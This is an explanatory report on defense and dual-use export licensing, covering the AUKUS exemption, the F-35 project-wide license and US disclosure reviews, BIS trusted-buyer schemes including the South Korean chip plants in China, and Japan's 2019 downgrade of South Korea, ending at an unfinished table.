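In October 2024, a month after the exemption began, two senior House Republicans also urged the White House to share more technology with Australia and the UK (Robertson, 2024, *House leaders urge White House to share more tech with Australia, UK*). They argued that the remaining restrictions could hinder competition with China.

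### Efforts to widen use in 2026

An exemption has no effect if exporters apply for licenses anyway, as many did after the 1985 COCOM reform. American and Australian ministers addressed this at their annual meeting in December 2025 by encouraging companies to use the exemptions as much as practicable. Senior officials confirmed the policy in letters on February 18, 2026.

The letters did not change the law. The Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising the AUKUS licence-free environment to support projects under AUKUS [and GWEO]*, a fact sheet prepared with the US Department of War, says that companies working on AUKUS projects or Australia's program to make guided weapons should use available exemptions "rather than defaulting to licence applications". It also recommends a separate exemption, section 126.4 of the ITAR, which covers certain transfers under agreements between governments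 and can apply to some items that the AUKUS exemption excludes. Governments had to ask companies to use the AUKUS exemption 17 months after it began, which suggests that many companies were still applying for licenses out of habit or caution.

The UK widened its own scheme on April 8, 2026. Its open general license now permits exports to the armed forces of all three countries "including when deployed", according to govdiff (2026), a site that tracks changes to British government web pages. In September the State Department narrowed its munitions controls on certain uncrewed underwater vehicles, effective October 19. Taking an item off the munitions list helps every buyer, including companies that never enrolled.

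AUKUS partners may lose their licensing advantage for less sensitive defense items. In December 2026, The Korea Daily's *ITAR general license* (2026) reported that the State Department was seeking to stop requiring case-by-case licenses for these items, which would also help South Korea.

None of these steps affects government-to-government sales, which made up most US–Australian defense trade as of 2023, and the 30- and 45-day deadlines do not apply to them. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of the most sensitive technology may be available only through these sales. One commenter told the State Department that AUKUS could not succeed without similar changes to government sales, and the department answered that the subject was outside the scope of its rule. Australia's purchases of American missiles are therefore more likely to be delayed by contracting, a wait for a production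 slot or a disclosure review than by export licensing.

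## Project-wide licenses, the F-35 and the disclosure reviews behind them

The AUKUS exemption frees trade between whole countries. In 2000 the United States tried a different approach, approving a multinational weapons program once and letting its suppliers work under that approval. The main test was the F-35 fighter, then called the Joint Strike Fighter, but few companies used the approval. The approval also excluded the most sensitive data, which partners could receive only after the US military approved its release in a disclosure review.

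### The Defense Trade Security Initiative

The US Secretary of State announced the Defense Trade Security Initiative at a NATO meeting in Florence on May 24, 2000. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Trade Security Initiative* (2001) lists its 17 measures and their progress. American aerospace companies had complained through the late 1990s that slow licensing lost them business, and one German customer, DaimlerChrysler Aerospace, said it would look for satellite parts outside the United States. The Clinton administration also wanted to narrow the technological gap between American and other NATO forces.

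Three of the measures created comprehensive authorizations for programs involving NATO members, Australia and Japan, with Sweden added in 2001. A major program authorization covers everything one American exporter will supply to a commercial program. It could last eight years instead of the usual four, according to FAS's copy of the original list, *Seventeen Agreed Proposals to Defense Trade Security Initiative*. A major project authorization covers exports connected with a foreign government's commercial purchase. The broadest, the Global Project Authorization (GPA), lets many companies export under a cooperative project that governments have agreed on.

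By August 2001, most of the 17 measures were in effect. The Aerospace Industries Association, an American trade group, said the measures had not yet made licensing much faster.

### How the F-35 authorization worked

Eight countries joined the United States in developing the F-35: the United Kingdom, Italy, the Netherlands, Turkey, Denmark, Norway, Canada and Australia. Earlier joint programs had usually guaranteed each partner's industry a share of the work, but companies generally had to compete for F-35 contracts. A supplier that could not get technical data before bidding closed therefore lost its chance. GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (2003) reports that the program's first phase needed more than 400 export authorizations and amendments. Officials expected the development phase, which began in October 2001, to need more than 1,000.

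The State Department sent the F-35's GPA to Congress in September 2002, judging by Aviation Week's *JSF export license marks breakthrough for reform initiative, officials say*, and approved it in October. Companies could not use it until March 2003, because suppliers were worried about liability and the cost of compliance. Lewis reported in Flight International that the last obstacle was the wording on liability after the GPA expired at the end of the development phase. Setting it up therefore took nearly three years from the announcement of the initiative, about as long as the AUKUS exemption took from the announcement of that partnership. No published source gives the date when talks on the F-35's own authorization began, though Jon Schreiber, the program's director of international programs, spoke of "the last few years" of work.

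The State and Defense Departments and Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, agreed in advance which data companies could export and on what conditions. The two departments also drew up a list of approved companies. An American company on the list could submit a standard "implementing agreement" with an approved foreign company, and the State Department aimed to clear it in five days. The first such agreement let Lockheed Martin send information to Flightstat Datalink, an Australian company that wanted to bid for the aircraft's crash-proof flight recorder. The department approved it in four business days, when ordinary agreements averaged 56 days.

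The GPA excluded all classified information and some unclassified data on stealth, radar and propulsion. Schreiber expected it to cover about 70% of the program's technical agreements. If those had taken four days and the rest 56 days, the average would have fallen to about 20 days. A supplier working on the radar might still have waited 56 days. Schreiber hoped, though, that officials freed from routine cases would have more time for the difficult ones.

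### Why only three companies used it

By early 2006 the approved list had grown to 46 American and 446 foreign companies, but only three of the American companies had used the GPA, according to GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2006). In 2005 the State Department approved two implementing agreements submitted in 2004. It received only one new agreement in 2005, which it returned without action.

Officials and Lockheed Martin blamed the compliance rules. A company using the GPA had to meet special requirements for electronic records and data security, which could mean building new databases. Small companies found this especially hard. The GPA was also due to expire when the development phase ended unless the State Department renewed it for production, so a company could not be sure how long its investment would be useful.

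Meanwhile, ordinary licensing had become faster for the same kind of export. The Pentagon's Defense Technology Security Administration began screening license applications for simple, non-sensitive items and typically finished those in two to five days. That figure excludes the State Department's handling time, but it suggests the GPA saved less time than the comparison with 56 days implies.

Companies made much more use of an exemption for bids. It allowed approved American contractors to send foreign companies the unclassified drawings or specifications they needed to prepare an offer, but not design methods, engineering analysis or manufacturing know-how. The F-35 program office had to authorize and record each release, and by early 2006 it had certified 350 requests. The exemption removed the need for a license at the bidding stage, when a few weeks' delay could lose a supplier the contract.

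Officials also discussed draft applications with companies before the companies applied. These consultations usually shortened the formal review, but they could take up to six months, which did not count toward the official review time.

### What partners experienced

One partner government told GAO in 2003 that license delays had hurt its companies. Some American firms did not want the paperwork of including a foreign bidder, and some foreign firms could not get a license in time to bid. Lockheed Martin said it had not excluded any foreign supplier for this reason but feared it might happen. Poor planning was part of the problem, since the company could forecast its license needs only three months ahead. It later drew up a longer-term plan on GAO's recommendation.

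GAO could not update its account of the partners' views in 2006 because the partners were negotiating the production agreement and declined to discuss technology transfer. Moore, Ito and colleagues interviewed nine people from British industry and seven from government for *Impact of U.S. Export Control and Technology Transfer Regime* (2011). Interviewees generally estimated that F-35 requests took six to nine months in Washington. One company said that after a fire at a supplier's plant, it decided to wait for the supplier to rebuild because getting American approval for a replacement would have been harder.

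The sample is small, and the people in it disagreed about how serious the delays were. When asked whether US requirements had caused major delays, the industry representatives gave an average score of 6.0 out of 10 and the officials gave 5.3. Several said it was difficult to separate the effects of export controls from the ordinary problems of a complex project. British firms also had to send their requests through an American company, so their estimates may include time before the US government received the requests.

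There is little evidence of leaks under the GPA. State Department officials said that by early 2005, companies had disclosed 23 potential export violations connected with the F-35. Only one involved the GPA, and eight had occurred before it existed. Two of the others involved stealth technology, which the GPA did not cover. But so few companies used the GPA that its record is almost no help in judging whether a project-wide license is safe.

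### The initiative's other fast tracks

When GAO reviewed the wider initiative in 2005, it found that exporters had made little use of several other measures too. The table also includes a later fast track for the war in Iraq. "Referred" applications are those the State Department's licensing office sent to other offices for review.

| Fast track | Time goal | Use and results to April 2004 or later |
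|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive authorizations | None for the initial approval | Three applications and two approvals, for the F-35 and the European Eurofighter |
| NATO capability projects | 10 days, or 20 if referred | Generally missed for referred applications |
| Applications from allied embassies | 10 days, or 23 if referred | 425 applications; goal generally missed for referred ones |
| Exports for the Iraq war | 2 days, or 4 if referred | Medians of 7 days and 22 days in early fiscal 2004 |

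The United Kingdom submitted 307 of the embassy applications and Australia 113. Canada, the Netherlands and Romania submitted the other five, and most eligible allies never used the procedure. State Department officials said the Iraq applications were often incomplete and that staff kept them open while waiting for the missing documents instead of returning them. That would have lengthened the recorded times but may have spared exporters from starting again.

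The State Department said it had carried out its initiatives successfully, but it had not evaluated their effects. The median time for all munitions cases fell by half, from 26 days in fiscal 1999 to 13 in fiscal 2002. The fast tracks probably explain little of that drop, since there were only 425 embassy applications over several years and the department handled almost 55,000 cases in fiscal 2003 alone.

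### Who decides what an ally may receive

Even when the State Department is ready to license a commercial export, the Defense Department must make a separate disclosure decision about whether the technology can go to the recipient country. The State Department could approve an F-35 implementing agreement in days because officials had already settled which data could be released. For stealth data, the partners had to wait for further reviews.

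GAO's *Technology Release and Foreign Disclosure* (2026) describes the process for government-to-government sales, about 7,000 of which go through it each year. An ally's request first goes to the Army, Navy or Air Force, whichever owns the technology. A foreign disclosure officer or other specialist there checks that the request is complete and looks for a policy or past decision that already allows the same sort of release to that country. This stage can take from a few days to a year, although officials estimated that fewer than 10% of requests are delayed at this point.

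If the officer finds a policy or precedent, the request goes to DSCA, the agency that runs government sales, for final approval. One official estimated that more than 70% of cases continue existing sales, such as support or updates for equipment the ally already has. By that estimate, fewer than 2,100 cases a year need further review.

If there is no precedent, the military department can refuse the request or adopt a new policy, if it has the authority. Otherwise the request goes to one or more specialized reviews, with separate groups for stealth, secure communications, night vision, satellite navigation and missile technology. The National Disclosure Policy Committee, with members from the State Department, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, decides whether to make an exception to the national policy on sharing classified military information. An exception must fit US foreign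 policy and military objectives, benefit the United States, and be limited to what the purpose requires. The recipient must also protect the information as well as the United States would.

A request for a stealth fighter with night vision and satellite navigation could go through three specialized reviews as well as the committee's. A refusal in any of them blocks the sale, though officials often look for an alternative, such as a different radio. Each additional review also makes delay more likely. If four independent reviews each had a 90% chance of finishing within a month, the chance of all four doing so would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

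The committee has ten days to consider an exception. In 2006, according to GAO, a vote against an exception led to up to 20 more days of negotiation. The committee's chair could then decide, and members could appeal to the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense. The F-35 had received six exceptions by January 2006. The committee cannot order the stealth group or a military department to agree. Some of the other reviews have no fixed deadline. The National Security Agency, which leads the review of secure communications, aims for ten days but is not bound by that target. Neither of GAO's accounts mentions automatic approval when a reviewer is late.

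An ally can therefore have a signed agreement and still lack the information it expected. Several F-35 partners told GAO in 2003 that they needed technical data to plan their own maintenance, and one was unhappy with the pace of decisions. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in the 2015–2016 Congress, a subcommittee member complained that policy reviews had delayed fighter sales begun more than two years earlier. Those policy reviews may have included political objections as well as disclosure reviews.

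### Where requests get stuck

Defense Department officials told GAO that most cases pass without delay and only a small share become "entangled". Those cases tend to involve new technology or high-profile buyers, so allies can wait a long time for the equipment they most want even when few cases are delayed. GAO did not independently validate the officials' estimates, and the offices involved do not yet measure time in the same way.

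Nobody is in charge of the whole disclosure process, which officials called "hydra-headed". Each military department has its own procedures and database. If an ally asks the Army for a weapon with Navy components, the Army's disclosure officer may have to ask a Navy counterpart what the Navy's policy allows. The officer handling a request may not be cleared to know why it is delayed, in which case they cannot explain the delay to the ally. GAO did not test whether similar requests receive the same answer, so its evidence on consistency is more about procedures than decisions.

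Staff shortages add to the delay. Six of the ten organizations the Defense Department surveyed for a December 2024 report to Congress had missed review deadlines, and they blamed some of the delays on a lack of staff. The Navy estimated that it needed 126 more full-time employees for this work. Some disclosure officers in the field move to another post after six months to three years, often just as they become proficient. The department also cannot use the fees it charges on foreign sales to pay for these reviews.

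Much of the usual review time was spent waiting, as the war in Ukraine showed. One official said reviews that would normally have taken a year took weeks, and the department reported that some took only hours. Staff managed this by working overtime and setting aside other countries' requests. Reviewing every ally's requests that quickly would therefore require more staff or fewer cases.

### The case for slow reviews

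State Department officials told GAO that the reviews have to be deliberate because the technology is increasingly sophisticated and many offices have a stake in it. They considered speeding up the reviews potentially dangerous. A government can stop supplying spare parts to an ally that misuses them, but it cannot take back knowledge of how to detect a stealth aircraft, and the harm could affect every country that flies the aircraft.

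Some evidence suggests that schedules can influence these decisions. In 2003, some Defense Department officials told GAO that the F-35's goals had shaped decisions on technology transfer, when the department could have adjusted the goals to fit its disclosure policy. GAO warned that pressure to approve exports quickly could lead to inadequate reviews or to officials interpreting their authority too broadly. It did not report that any leak had resulted.

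British interviewees mostly accepted the need to protect sensitive technology. One official had no objection to a complex system for truly sensitive items, and another said European projects could be slower and more complicated. They mainly complained that Washington also controlled simple items, which diverted attention from the important ones. James Arbuthnot, then chairman of the House of Commons Defence Committee, said he would encourage British companies to design products without American-controlled parts.

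American companies have also complained that waits are unpredictable. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Critical Actions for Success* (2022) said that licenses took longer than the State Department advised and asked for realistic time estimates for each type of license. Such estimates would help companies schedule production without requiring officials to review anything less carefully.

Deciding more cases in advance could save time without weakening the review. The Defense Department already writes "anticipatory policies" that set out how it will treat a particular technology for a group of countries before any of them asks for it. It has also updated the national disclosure policy every quarter since 2017, giving military departments authority over more cases involving key allies or technologies. Officials said such changes save about ten business days for each case that no longer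 goes to the committee. This works like a trusted-partner tier inside the disclosure system, but it helps little with a new technology that no policy covers yet.

### The reforms of 2025–2026

The December 2024 report proposed several reforms, and an executive order in April 2025 told the Defense Department to consolidate its disclosure approvals. Officials said the order let them compel the separate offices to make some changes. They combined the reforms from both documents into a 33-action plan, began work in November 2025 and gave themselves a year to finish. A new board of senior officials oversees the changes. The department is developing common performance measures, including average review times and the number of late cases.

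By May 2026 the department had completed 26 of the 33 actions, and officials told GAO they were on track to finish the rest by November. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public confirmation that they did.

The count of completed actions is a poor measure of how long allies wait. The 2024 report had grouped its proposals into six categories, and in May 2026 the department listed only one category, on lessons from Ukraine, as complete. Work on staffing, stuck cases and performance measures continued. The department was also considering a shared database of past decisions, so that officers would not have to ask one another for policies. Some officials worried about its cost and the security risk of putting so much sensitive information in one place.

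Reviews other than disclosure also slow joint projects. The military departments made 73 new or amended cooperative arrangements with foreign partners in fiscal 2022 and 58 in fiscal 2025, according to GAO's *International Agreements* (2026). Officials attributed the decline partly to staff shortages and lengthy approvals. A GPA cannot cover any exports until there is an agreement between governments, so these delays come before a project-wide license can save any time.

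## Trusted countries and companies in US dual-use licensing

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has three schemes that let some foreign buyers receive controlled dual-use goods without individual licenses. Strategic Trade Authorization, from 2011, covers buyers in listed countries who sign a statement. License Exception IEC, from 2024, covers countries that have adopted controls equivalent to the American ones. The validated end-user program, from 2007, covers companies that US agencies have vetted by name, including some in China. South Korea belonged to Strategic Trade Authorization from the start but did not qualify for IEC when it launched. In 2025, BIS withdrew validated end-user status from South Korean chipmakers' plants in China.

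### Strategic Trade Authorization

The Obama administration announced an overhaul of export controls in 2009. An early part of it was a licensing exemption called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the final rule, *Export Control Reform Initiative*, on June 16, 2011. The exemption covers specified items going to countries where BIS saw a relatively low risk of misuse. The rule gave the broadest access to 36 countries, including most of NATO, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Eight others, including India, Israel, Singapore and Taiwan, could receive a narrower range of goods. Neither the buyers nor their governments had to apply for the exemption.

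STA replaces the license with an exchange of documents. For example, an American company selling aircraft parts to a Dutch repair firm first gives the firm each part's classification number on the Commerce Control List. The company does not have to repeat the number for later shipments as long as the number is still accurate. Before the first shipment, the Dutch firm signs a statement that identifies the parts, acknowledges that they will be shipped under STA, and accepts limits on what it may do with them. If it later sends some of them to an Italian firm under STA, it must first get a similar statement from that firm.

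These statements let officials trace the goods afterwards. In *License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA)* (2014), a set of answers to exporters' questions, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it routinely checks goods sent under STA and asks foreign companies for the statements if they have passed the goods on. A missing statement is a violation even if the goods went to a harmless user. Private buyers of "600 series" items, which are mostly military goods that the State Department used to control, must also agree to a check. BIS can check any item under its rules, licensed or not, so this promise mainly secures the buyer's cooperation.

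*New export license exception STA now available* (2011), a briefing by the law firm Perkins Coie, reported that BIS expected STA to eliminate up to 3,000 licenses. That forecast does not show how many exporters switched, and some had good reasons not to. BIS reviews the item and the buyer before granting a license, but under STA the exporter has to judge whether the item qualifies and is responsible for any mistake. The buyer also has to sign a document that exposes it to enforcement by a foreign government.

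Buyers can also lose some freedom to resell. Under the statement published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, they cannot use parts of another exemption that allows certain re-exports without a license. A Dutch distributor with customers in many countries might therefore prefer its American supplier to get a license. STA is most useful to companies that ship the same parts to the same factory every month, because they can prepare the paperwork once and avoid repeated applications. For a single order, an exporter may find it easier to wait for a license than to explain American regulations to a small customer.

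### License Exception IEC

Under Implemented Export Controls (IEC), a country's access depends on which exports it controls itself. American controls on chipmaking equipment achieve little if a Japanese or Dutch company can sell China a similar machine. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded COCOM, does not prevent such sales. GAO noted in 2008 that Wassenaar members tell one another about the licenses they refuse, but any member may approve a sale that another has refused.

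On September 6, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced new controls on certain items for quantum computing, advanced chipmaking and the 3D printing of metal parts. The rule, *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions*, also created a license exception, IEC, for countries that had adopted equivalent technical controls on the same items. BIS publishes a chart of eligible items and destinations on its website and updates it as more countries qualify. An exporter using IEC classifies the item, checks the chart and keeps records, but does not apply for a license.

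The first eligible countries were close Western European allies plus Australia and Japan, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Qualms About Quantum*. South Korea was not among them, although it had been in STA's top group for 13 years. Its buyers could still expect to get the equipment because, as Troutman Pepper (2024) reports, BIS presumes it will approve licenses for the new items to countries in its trusted groups and deny them for destinations such as China. IEC therefore saves buyers in eligible countries the wait for a license that would probably have been approved.

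IEC follows the same approach as section 5(k), which in the 1980s offered easier licensing to countries that matched COCOM's controls. Governments now have a clearer target, because BIS lists both the items they need to control and the countries that have done so. But the test concerns the technical scope of a country's rules, and a government can copy a control list much faster than it can train customs officers and investigators to enforce it.

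### How a company becomes a validated end-user

A list of trusted countries is no help to buyers in China, which many US controls are meant to restrict. In June 2007 BIS created the validated end-user program for companies there, and it extended the program to India later that year. (A version for data centers came in 2024.)

GAO's 2008 review describes how a company joins. The company, or someone applying for it, lists the items it wants and the sites that will receive them, and agrees to visits by US officials. Commerce examines its ownership, its record under earlier licenses, its plan for following the rules, and whether the items suit its business. Intelligence agencies also check the company. A committee from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State then votes. The vote must be unanimous to admit a company or add items to its authorization, but a simple majority can remove either.

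The program had to compete with two kinds of license. GAO compared the three as they stood in 2008:

| | Individual license | Special comprehensive license | Validated end-user status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | Exporter | Exporter | Buyer |
| Coverage | A transaction or series of transactions with one recipient | Repeated exports without a review of each | Eligible items sent to approved sites |
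| Duration | Usually 2 years | 4 years, with a possible 4-year extension | Until revoked |
| Compliance system | No formal program required | Formal programs for exporter and recipient | Buyer must describe its system |

A validated end-user must keep records and use the items only at approved sites and for civilian purposes. BIS also sends each company a confidential letter with further conditions, which may require it to screen its customers or limit the kinds of chips it makes. Commerce planned to review every company twice a year, using public data, intelligence and the company's own reports, and could then inspect a site.

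BIS admitted the first five companies in October 2007. Two were Chinese subsidiaries of American firms, two were joint ventures with some Chinese ownership, and the fifth was SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, whose shares traded in New York and Hong Kong. FreightWaves' *Commerce approves first 5 Chinese firms for VEU status* reports that the five received $54.3 million of American goods under license in 2006, about 18% of all licensed exports to China. They had accounted for 150 licenses between 2002 and 2006, or about 30 a year, so the program would have saved reviewers little work at first even if every supplier had used it.

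### Why suppliers kept using licenses

In the program's first nine months, about 6% of American exports of chipmaking equipment to China went through it, and 94% went under licenses. Most buyers in China were not validated, so those figures exaggerate the reluctance to use the program. By June 2008, only one of the three companies approved for chipmaking equipment or materials had received any under the program, which is a better sign of low use.

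Few suppliers seem to have applied for new licenses they did not need, since Commerce had issued only three for items that could have gone through the program. Suppliers were mostly using licenses they already had. One validated company was still upgrading its administrative systems and planned to switch from its special comprehensive license in the fall. Another blamed a slowdown in its industry.

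Commerce also made the program less attractive. In April 2008 it asked the five companies to obtain End-User Statements from the Chinese government, so that American officials could inspect their sites under a 2004 agreement with China. The program's rules did not require these statements, which were already mandatory for licensed exports worth more than $50,000. One company told GAO that some of its suppliers had kept using their licenses to avoid the extra paperwork.

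The program did have benefits that these figures don't measure. Two of the companies said the program made long-term planning easier because they no longer had to wonder whether each license would arrive. A validated buyer also did not have to rely on its supplier to apply.

Commerce hoped that fewer applications from well-known buyers would let its staff examine unfamiliar buyers more closely. One of its office directors doubted this, because applications were increasing every year and the department's resources were limited. The director thought the time saved might only keep scrutiny at its existing level.

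### The dispute over inspections

Commerce called site visits critical to the program, but it admitted the first five companies before settling how to conduct the visits. That month, China's commerce ministry barred companies in China from hosting foreign export control inspectors without its permission. The Chinese government also asked the United States to admit no more companies until the two sides agreed on terms.

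By September 2008, the United States and China had still not reached an inspection agreement specific to the program. Commerce had requested one visit under the 2004 agreement and then agreed with China to postpone it. US agencies had not settled how to choose sites to inspect, and the American export control officer in Beijing told GAO it was unclear how an inspection would work. GAO recommended suspending the program in China until Commerce had a suitable agreement and procedures.

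Commerce rejected the premise, saying that the 2004 agreement already allowed inspections of goods sent under the program, and that it had general procedures for checking goods abroad but had to plan each visit individually. It conceded that the Chinese statements were cumbersome and said talks on a simpler arrangement were nearly finished. It also objected to calling the companies "trusted", because they had passed a rigorous screening. GAO replied that Commerce officials used the word themselves, including in testimony to Congress.

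GAO was right that Commerce had started the program too early, but GAO did not show that licensed exports were inspected any better. About 62% of the 1,466 licenses that Commerce approved for chipmaking equipment and materials for China in fiscal 2002–2007 required a check after delivery, but Commerce would not let GAO publish how many checks it had made. The checks also depended on Chinese cooperation, and China had limited their number and scope before 2004. The clearer advantage of a license was that several agencies reviewed the sale before the equipment left the United States.

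Commerce kept the program going. In December 2008 its under secretary, Mario Mancuso, responded to a critical newspaper article and said that the program did not give companies access to "strategic military equipment" (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Statement of Under Secretary of Commerce Mario Mancuso* (2008)). Commerce expanded the list in April 2009, and the Wisconsin Project's *Newest Designation Reinforces Concerns About Validated End-User Program* renewed the criticism of how companies were chosen. Critics had already called two of the first five companies too risky and suggested that a wish to cut paperwork had influenced the choice.

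### Relying on a government or on a company

When BIS exempts exports to an allied country with equivalent controls, it can rely on that country's officials to enforce them. A Dutch company that illegally sends controlled equipment to China breaks Dutch law too, and Dutch customs officers and prosecutors can act. BIS does not have to know the company in advance. But if a government enforces its rules badly, any company in the country could become a route for diversion. Japan and Norway enforced their rules badly in the Toshiba-Kongsberg case.

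In China, BIS has to rely mainly on a company's own records and on the company's wish to keep its access to American equipment. Chinese officials have little reason to stop an American machine from helping China's military, and they can keep American inspectors out. Vetting companies by name limits the exemption to a few companies and sites, but BIS has to keep watching each of them. BIS can also change its view of a company, as it did in December 2020 when it imposed special export restrictions on SMIC, one of the first five validated end-users, citing links to China's military industry.

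Having an owner in an allied country only partly solves this problem. South Korea can control its own exports and put pressure on Samsung's management in Seoul, but it cannot send inspectors into Samsung's plant in Xi'an without Chinese consent. So when BIS exempted the South Korean-owned plants in China, it relied much more on the companies than on their government.

### The South Korean plants in China

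SK hynix's memory-chip plant in Wuxi had been on the validated list since 2010 and Samsung's plant in Xi'an since 2013. In October 2022 the United States broadly restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China, which also affected foreign-owned plants. BIS gave the two companies a waiver so they could keep supplying their factories.

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the waiver with a much wider version of the plants' existing validated end-user status. Its *Existing Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2023) let the plants receive almost any item under BIS control that they needed to develop or make memory chips. The main exclusion was extreme ultraviolet equipment, which is used to make the most advanced chips. BIS said it had worked closely with the South Korean government to avoid disrupting chip supplies, according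 to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS says VEU program is loophole* (2025).

The wider status lasted 26 months. On August 29, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) that it was closing a "Biden-era loophole". It argued mostly on grounds of competition, since no American-owned chip plant in China had the same privilege. The companies lost their status because the policy had changed. BIS did not accuse the plants of diversion or of breaking their conditions in either the announcement or the rule that carried it out.

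The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) ended validated end-user status on December 31, 2025, for the plants in Xi'an and Wuxi and for a plant in Dalian that SK hynix had bought from Intel. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC lost the same status for its Nanjing plant on that date.

BIS estimated that the rule would add 1,000 license applications a year, about 3% of the number it processed in fiscal 2025. It put the extra burden at 495 hours, which is 1,000 times the 29.7 minutes it allows for filling in an application. Those hours don't include the wait for a decision, which is the biggest burden on companies. American suppliers were already waiting for licenses to send billions of dollars' worth of chipmaking equipment to China, according to a Reuters report cited by SiliconANGLE (2025).

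The companies lost a faster procedure and, probably, access to some equipment altogether. BIS said it intended to grant licenses for running the existing plants but not for expanding them or upgrading their technology. An application for routine spare parts might therefore succeed after a delay, but one for a new production line would probably fail.

### Licenses for one year at a time

On December 30, 2025, the day before the old status ended, The Star's *US approves Samsung, SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* (2025) reported that Samsung and SK Hynix had received annual licenses. These allow suppliers to send certain equipment and technology to the companies' plants in China, up to set quantities. One annual license can cover many shipments, so BIS may have received far fewer than the 1,000 extra applications it expected.

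The old status never gave the companies much legal certainty. It had no end date, but the committee could revoke it by majority vote, and in 2025 the companies had 120 days from the rule's publication to arrange licenses. Under an annual license, a company has about six months of access left on average, falling from a year in January to almost none in December, unless BIS revokes it early. By that measure, the new arrangement is slightly more secure. But the companies could reasonably have expected the old status to continue if they followed the rules, whereas they now have to negotiate every year with no assurance about the following one.

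This makes it harder to plan a factory, because companies buy and install equipment over several years. It can also encourage them to buy sooner. In *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*, Wang (2026) reported in August that both companies were increasing equipment spending through 2027 at their Chinese plants for NAND flash, the memory used for data storage. They were upgrading existing lines even though future access to Western equipment was becoming less predictable. If they are hurrying to buy before the rules tighten, the uncertainty is bringing forward investment that the United States wanted to limit. Unless the new equipment falls outside American controls, the upgrades also suggest that running a plant and upgrading it are harder to distinguish in practice than in the 2025 announcement.

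### The Dalian expansion

SK hynix wanted to fill unused space in its Dalian plant with American equipment. It argued that the extra production would help pay for two NAND plants in Marcy, New York, which its American subsidiary Solidigm planned to build for about $45 billion. The US government wanted the New York investment but not the Chinese expansion.

Solidigm's executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times between late August and early November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). They drafted several versions of the license applications with the department's help. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler held to the policy against expanding or upgrading Chinese plants, but the department did not formally refuse. The Treasury, which also had to waive its restrictions on investment in China, was waiting for Commerce to act. A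 federal tax credit for the New York project was due to expire at the end of the year.

*SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Korea Times, reports that Solidigm dropped the New York plan in early December. The licenses for Dalian still had not arrived. One of Reuters' sources said a weaker NAND market had also contributed, and prices had fallen across all product lines in November, so the licensing delay was probably not the only cause. Solidigm said it was still considering sites around the world and had made no decision.

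More licensing officers would not have prevented this delay, because senior officials had met the company repeatedly and faced a conflict between two government aims. An early refusal might have served the company better than months of talks, since the company could have sought other financing for the New York plants while the market was stronger.

The supply of maintenance equipment for the Dalian plant was also uncertain. In early November, less than two months before the 2026 licenses were due to expire, SK hynix was still negotiating a separate license to cover that equipment in 2027.

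Governments can also withdraw preferred status from a whole country, as Japan did with South Korea in 2019, though this usually does more diplomatic damage than removing three factories from a list.

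## Japan's removal of South Korea from its preferred list, 2019–2023

On July 4, 2019, Japan began requiring individual licenses for exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea. Eight weeks later it removed South Korea from its list of preferred destinations. Japan cited weak South Korean export controls and a lack of consultation about them. South Korea called the measures retaliation for court rulings on wartime forced labor. Japan restored South Korea's status in July 2023, but by then South Korean chipmakers had found other suppliers for much of the hydrogen fluoride they used to buy from Japan.

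### The preferred list and its bulk licenses

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) called its preferred destinations "white countries" until August 2019, when it renamed them Group A. According to Takayama's *An Update of Licensing Policies and Procedures on Export Controls*, a country qualified by joining the main treaties on weapons of mass destruction and all the multilateral export control groups. It also needed "catch-all" controls, which can require a license even for unlisted goods if they might end up in a weapons program. The list had 27 countries in 2019. South Korea had been on it since 2004 and was the only Asian country included.

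Exports to preferred countries were exempt from Japan's own catch-all controls. Exporters could also send them many listed goods under a bulk license, which covers repeated shipments for up to three years. CISTEC's *On the Update of the Application of Export Controls* (2019), a guide by a Japanese non-governmental center on export controls, describes three main kinds:

| License | Destinations | What the exporter needs |
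|---|---|---|
| General bulk | Preferred countries only | Fairly simple internal checks |
| Special general bulk | Members of the export control groups | Strict internal checks |
| Special bulk | Established customers | Strict internal checks and a continuing business relationship |

A country removed from the list lost only the general bulk license and the exemption from catch-all controls. Large Japanese exporters would usually have held one of the stricter licenses already, so the loss mattered most to smaller companies with simple internal checks.

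### What changed in July and August 2019

METI announced the new rules on July 1 and put them into effect three days later. The rules ended bulk licensing for South Korean purchases of fluorinated polyimide, a film used in phone displays; photoresist, a light-sensitive coating used to print circuits on silicon wafers; and hydrogen fluoride, which is used to etch and clean the wafers and also to make the nerve agent sarin.

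Exporters now needed a license for each contract, though not for each shipment. They had to provide a certificate in which the buyer promised to seek consent before any retransfer and not to use the material for military purposes. They also had to apply to METI's headquarters in Tokyo instead of a local office, according to Hashimoto and Morita's *Japan to tighten export restrictions to Korea*.

The rules applied only to the advanced grades on Japan's control list. They covered most of the high-purity hydrogen fluoride used in chipmaking, but only the photoresist made for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) equipment. Photoresist for the chips then in mass production needed no license.

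On August 2 the Cabinet approved South Korea's removal from the preferred list, effective August 28. Hashimoto and Morita say that Japan had never removed a country before. The removal had much less practical effect than the July rules, because most other listed goods could still go to South Korea under the stricter bulk licenses.

### How long the reviews took

METI's standard period for reviewing an individual license was 90 days. Takayama expected harmless exports to take 40 to 50 days, while Hashimoto and Morita put the usual time at about three months. CISTEC's *On the Revision of Japan's Application of Export Controls* (2019) gives the actual review times up to November 1, and news reports supply most of the approval dates:

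| Material | First approval | Review time |
|---|---|---|
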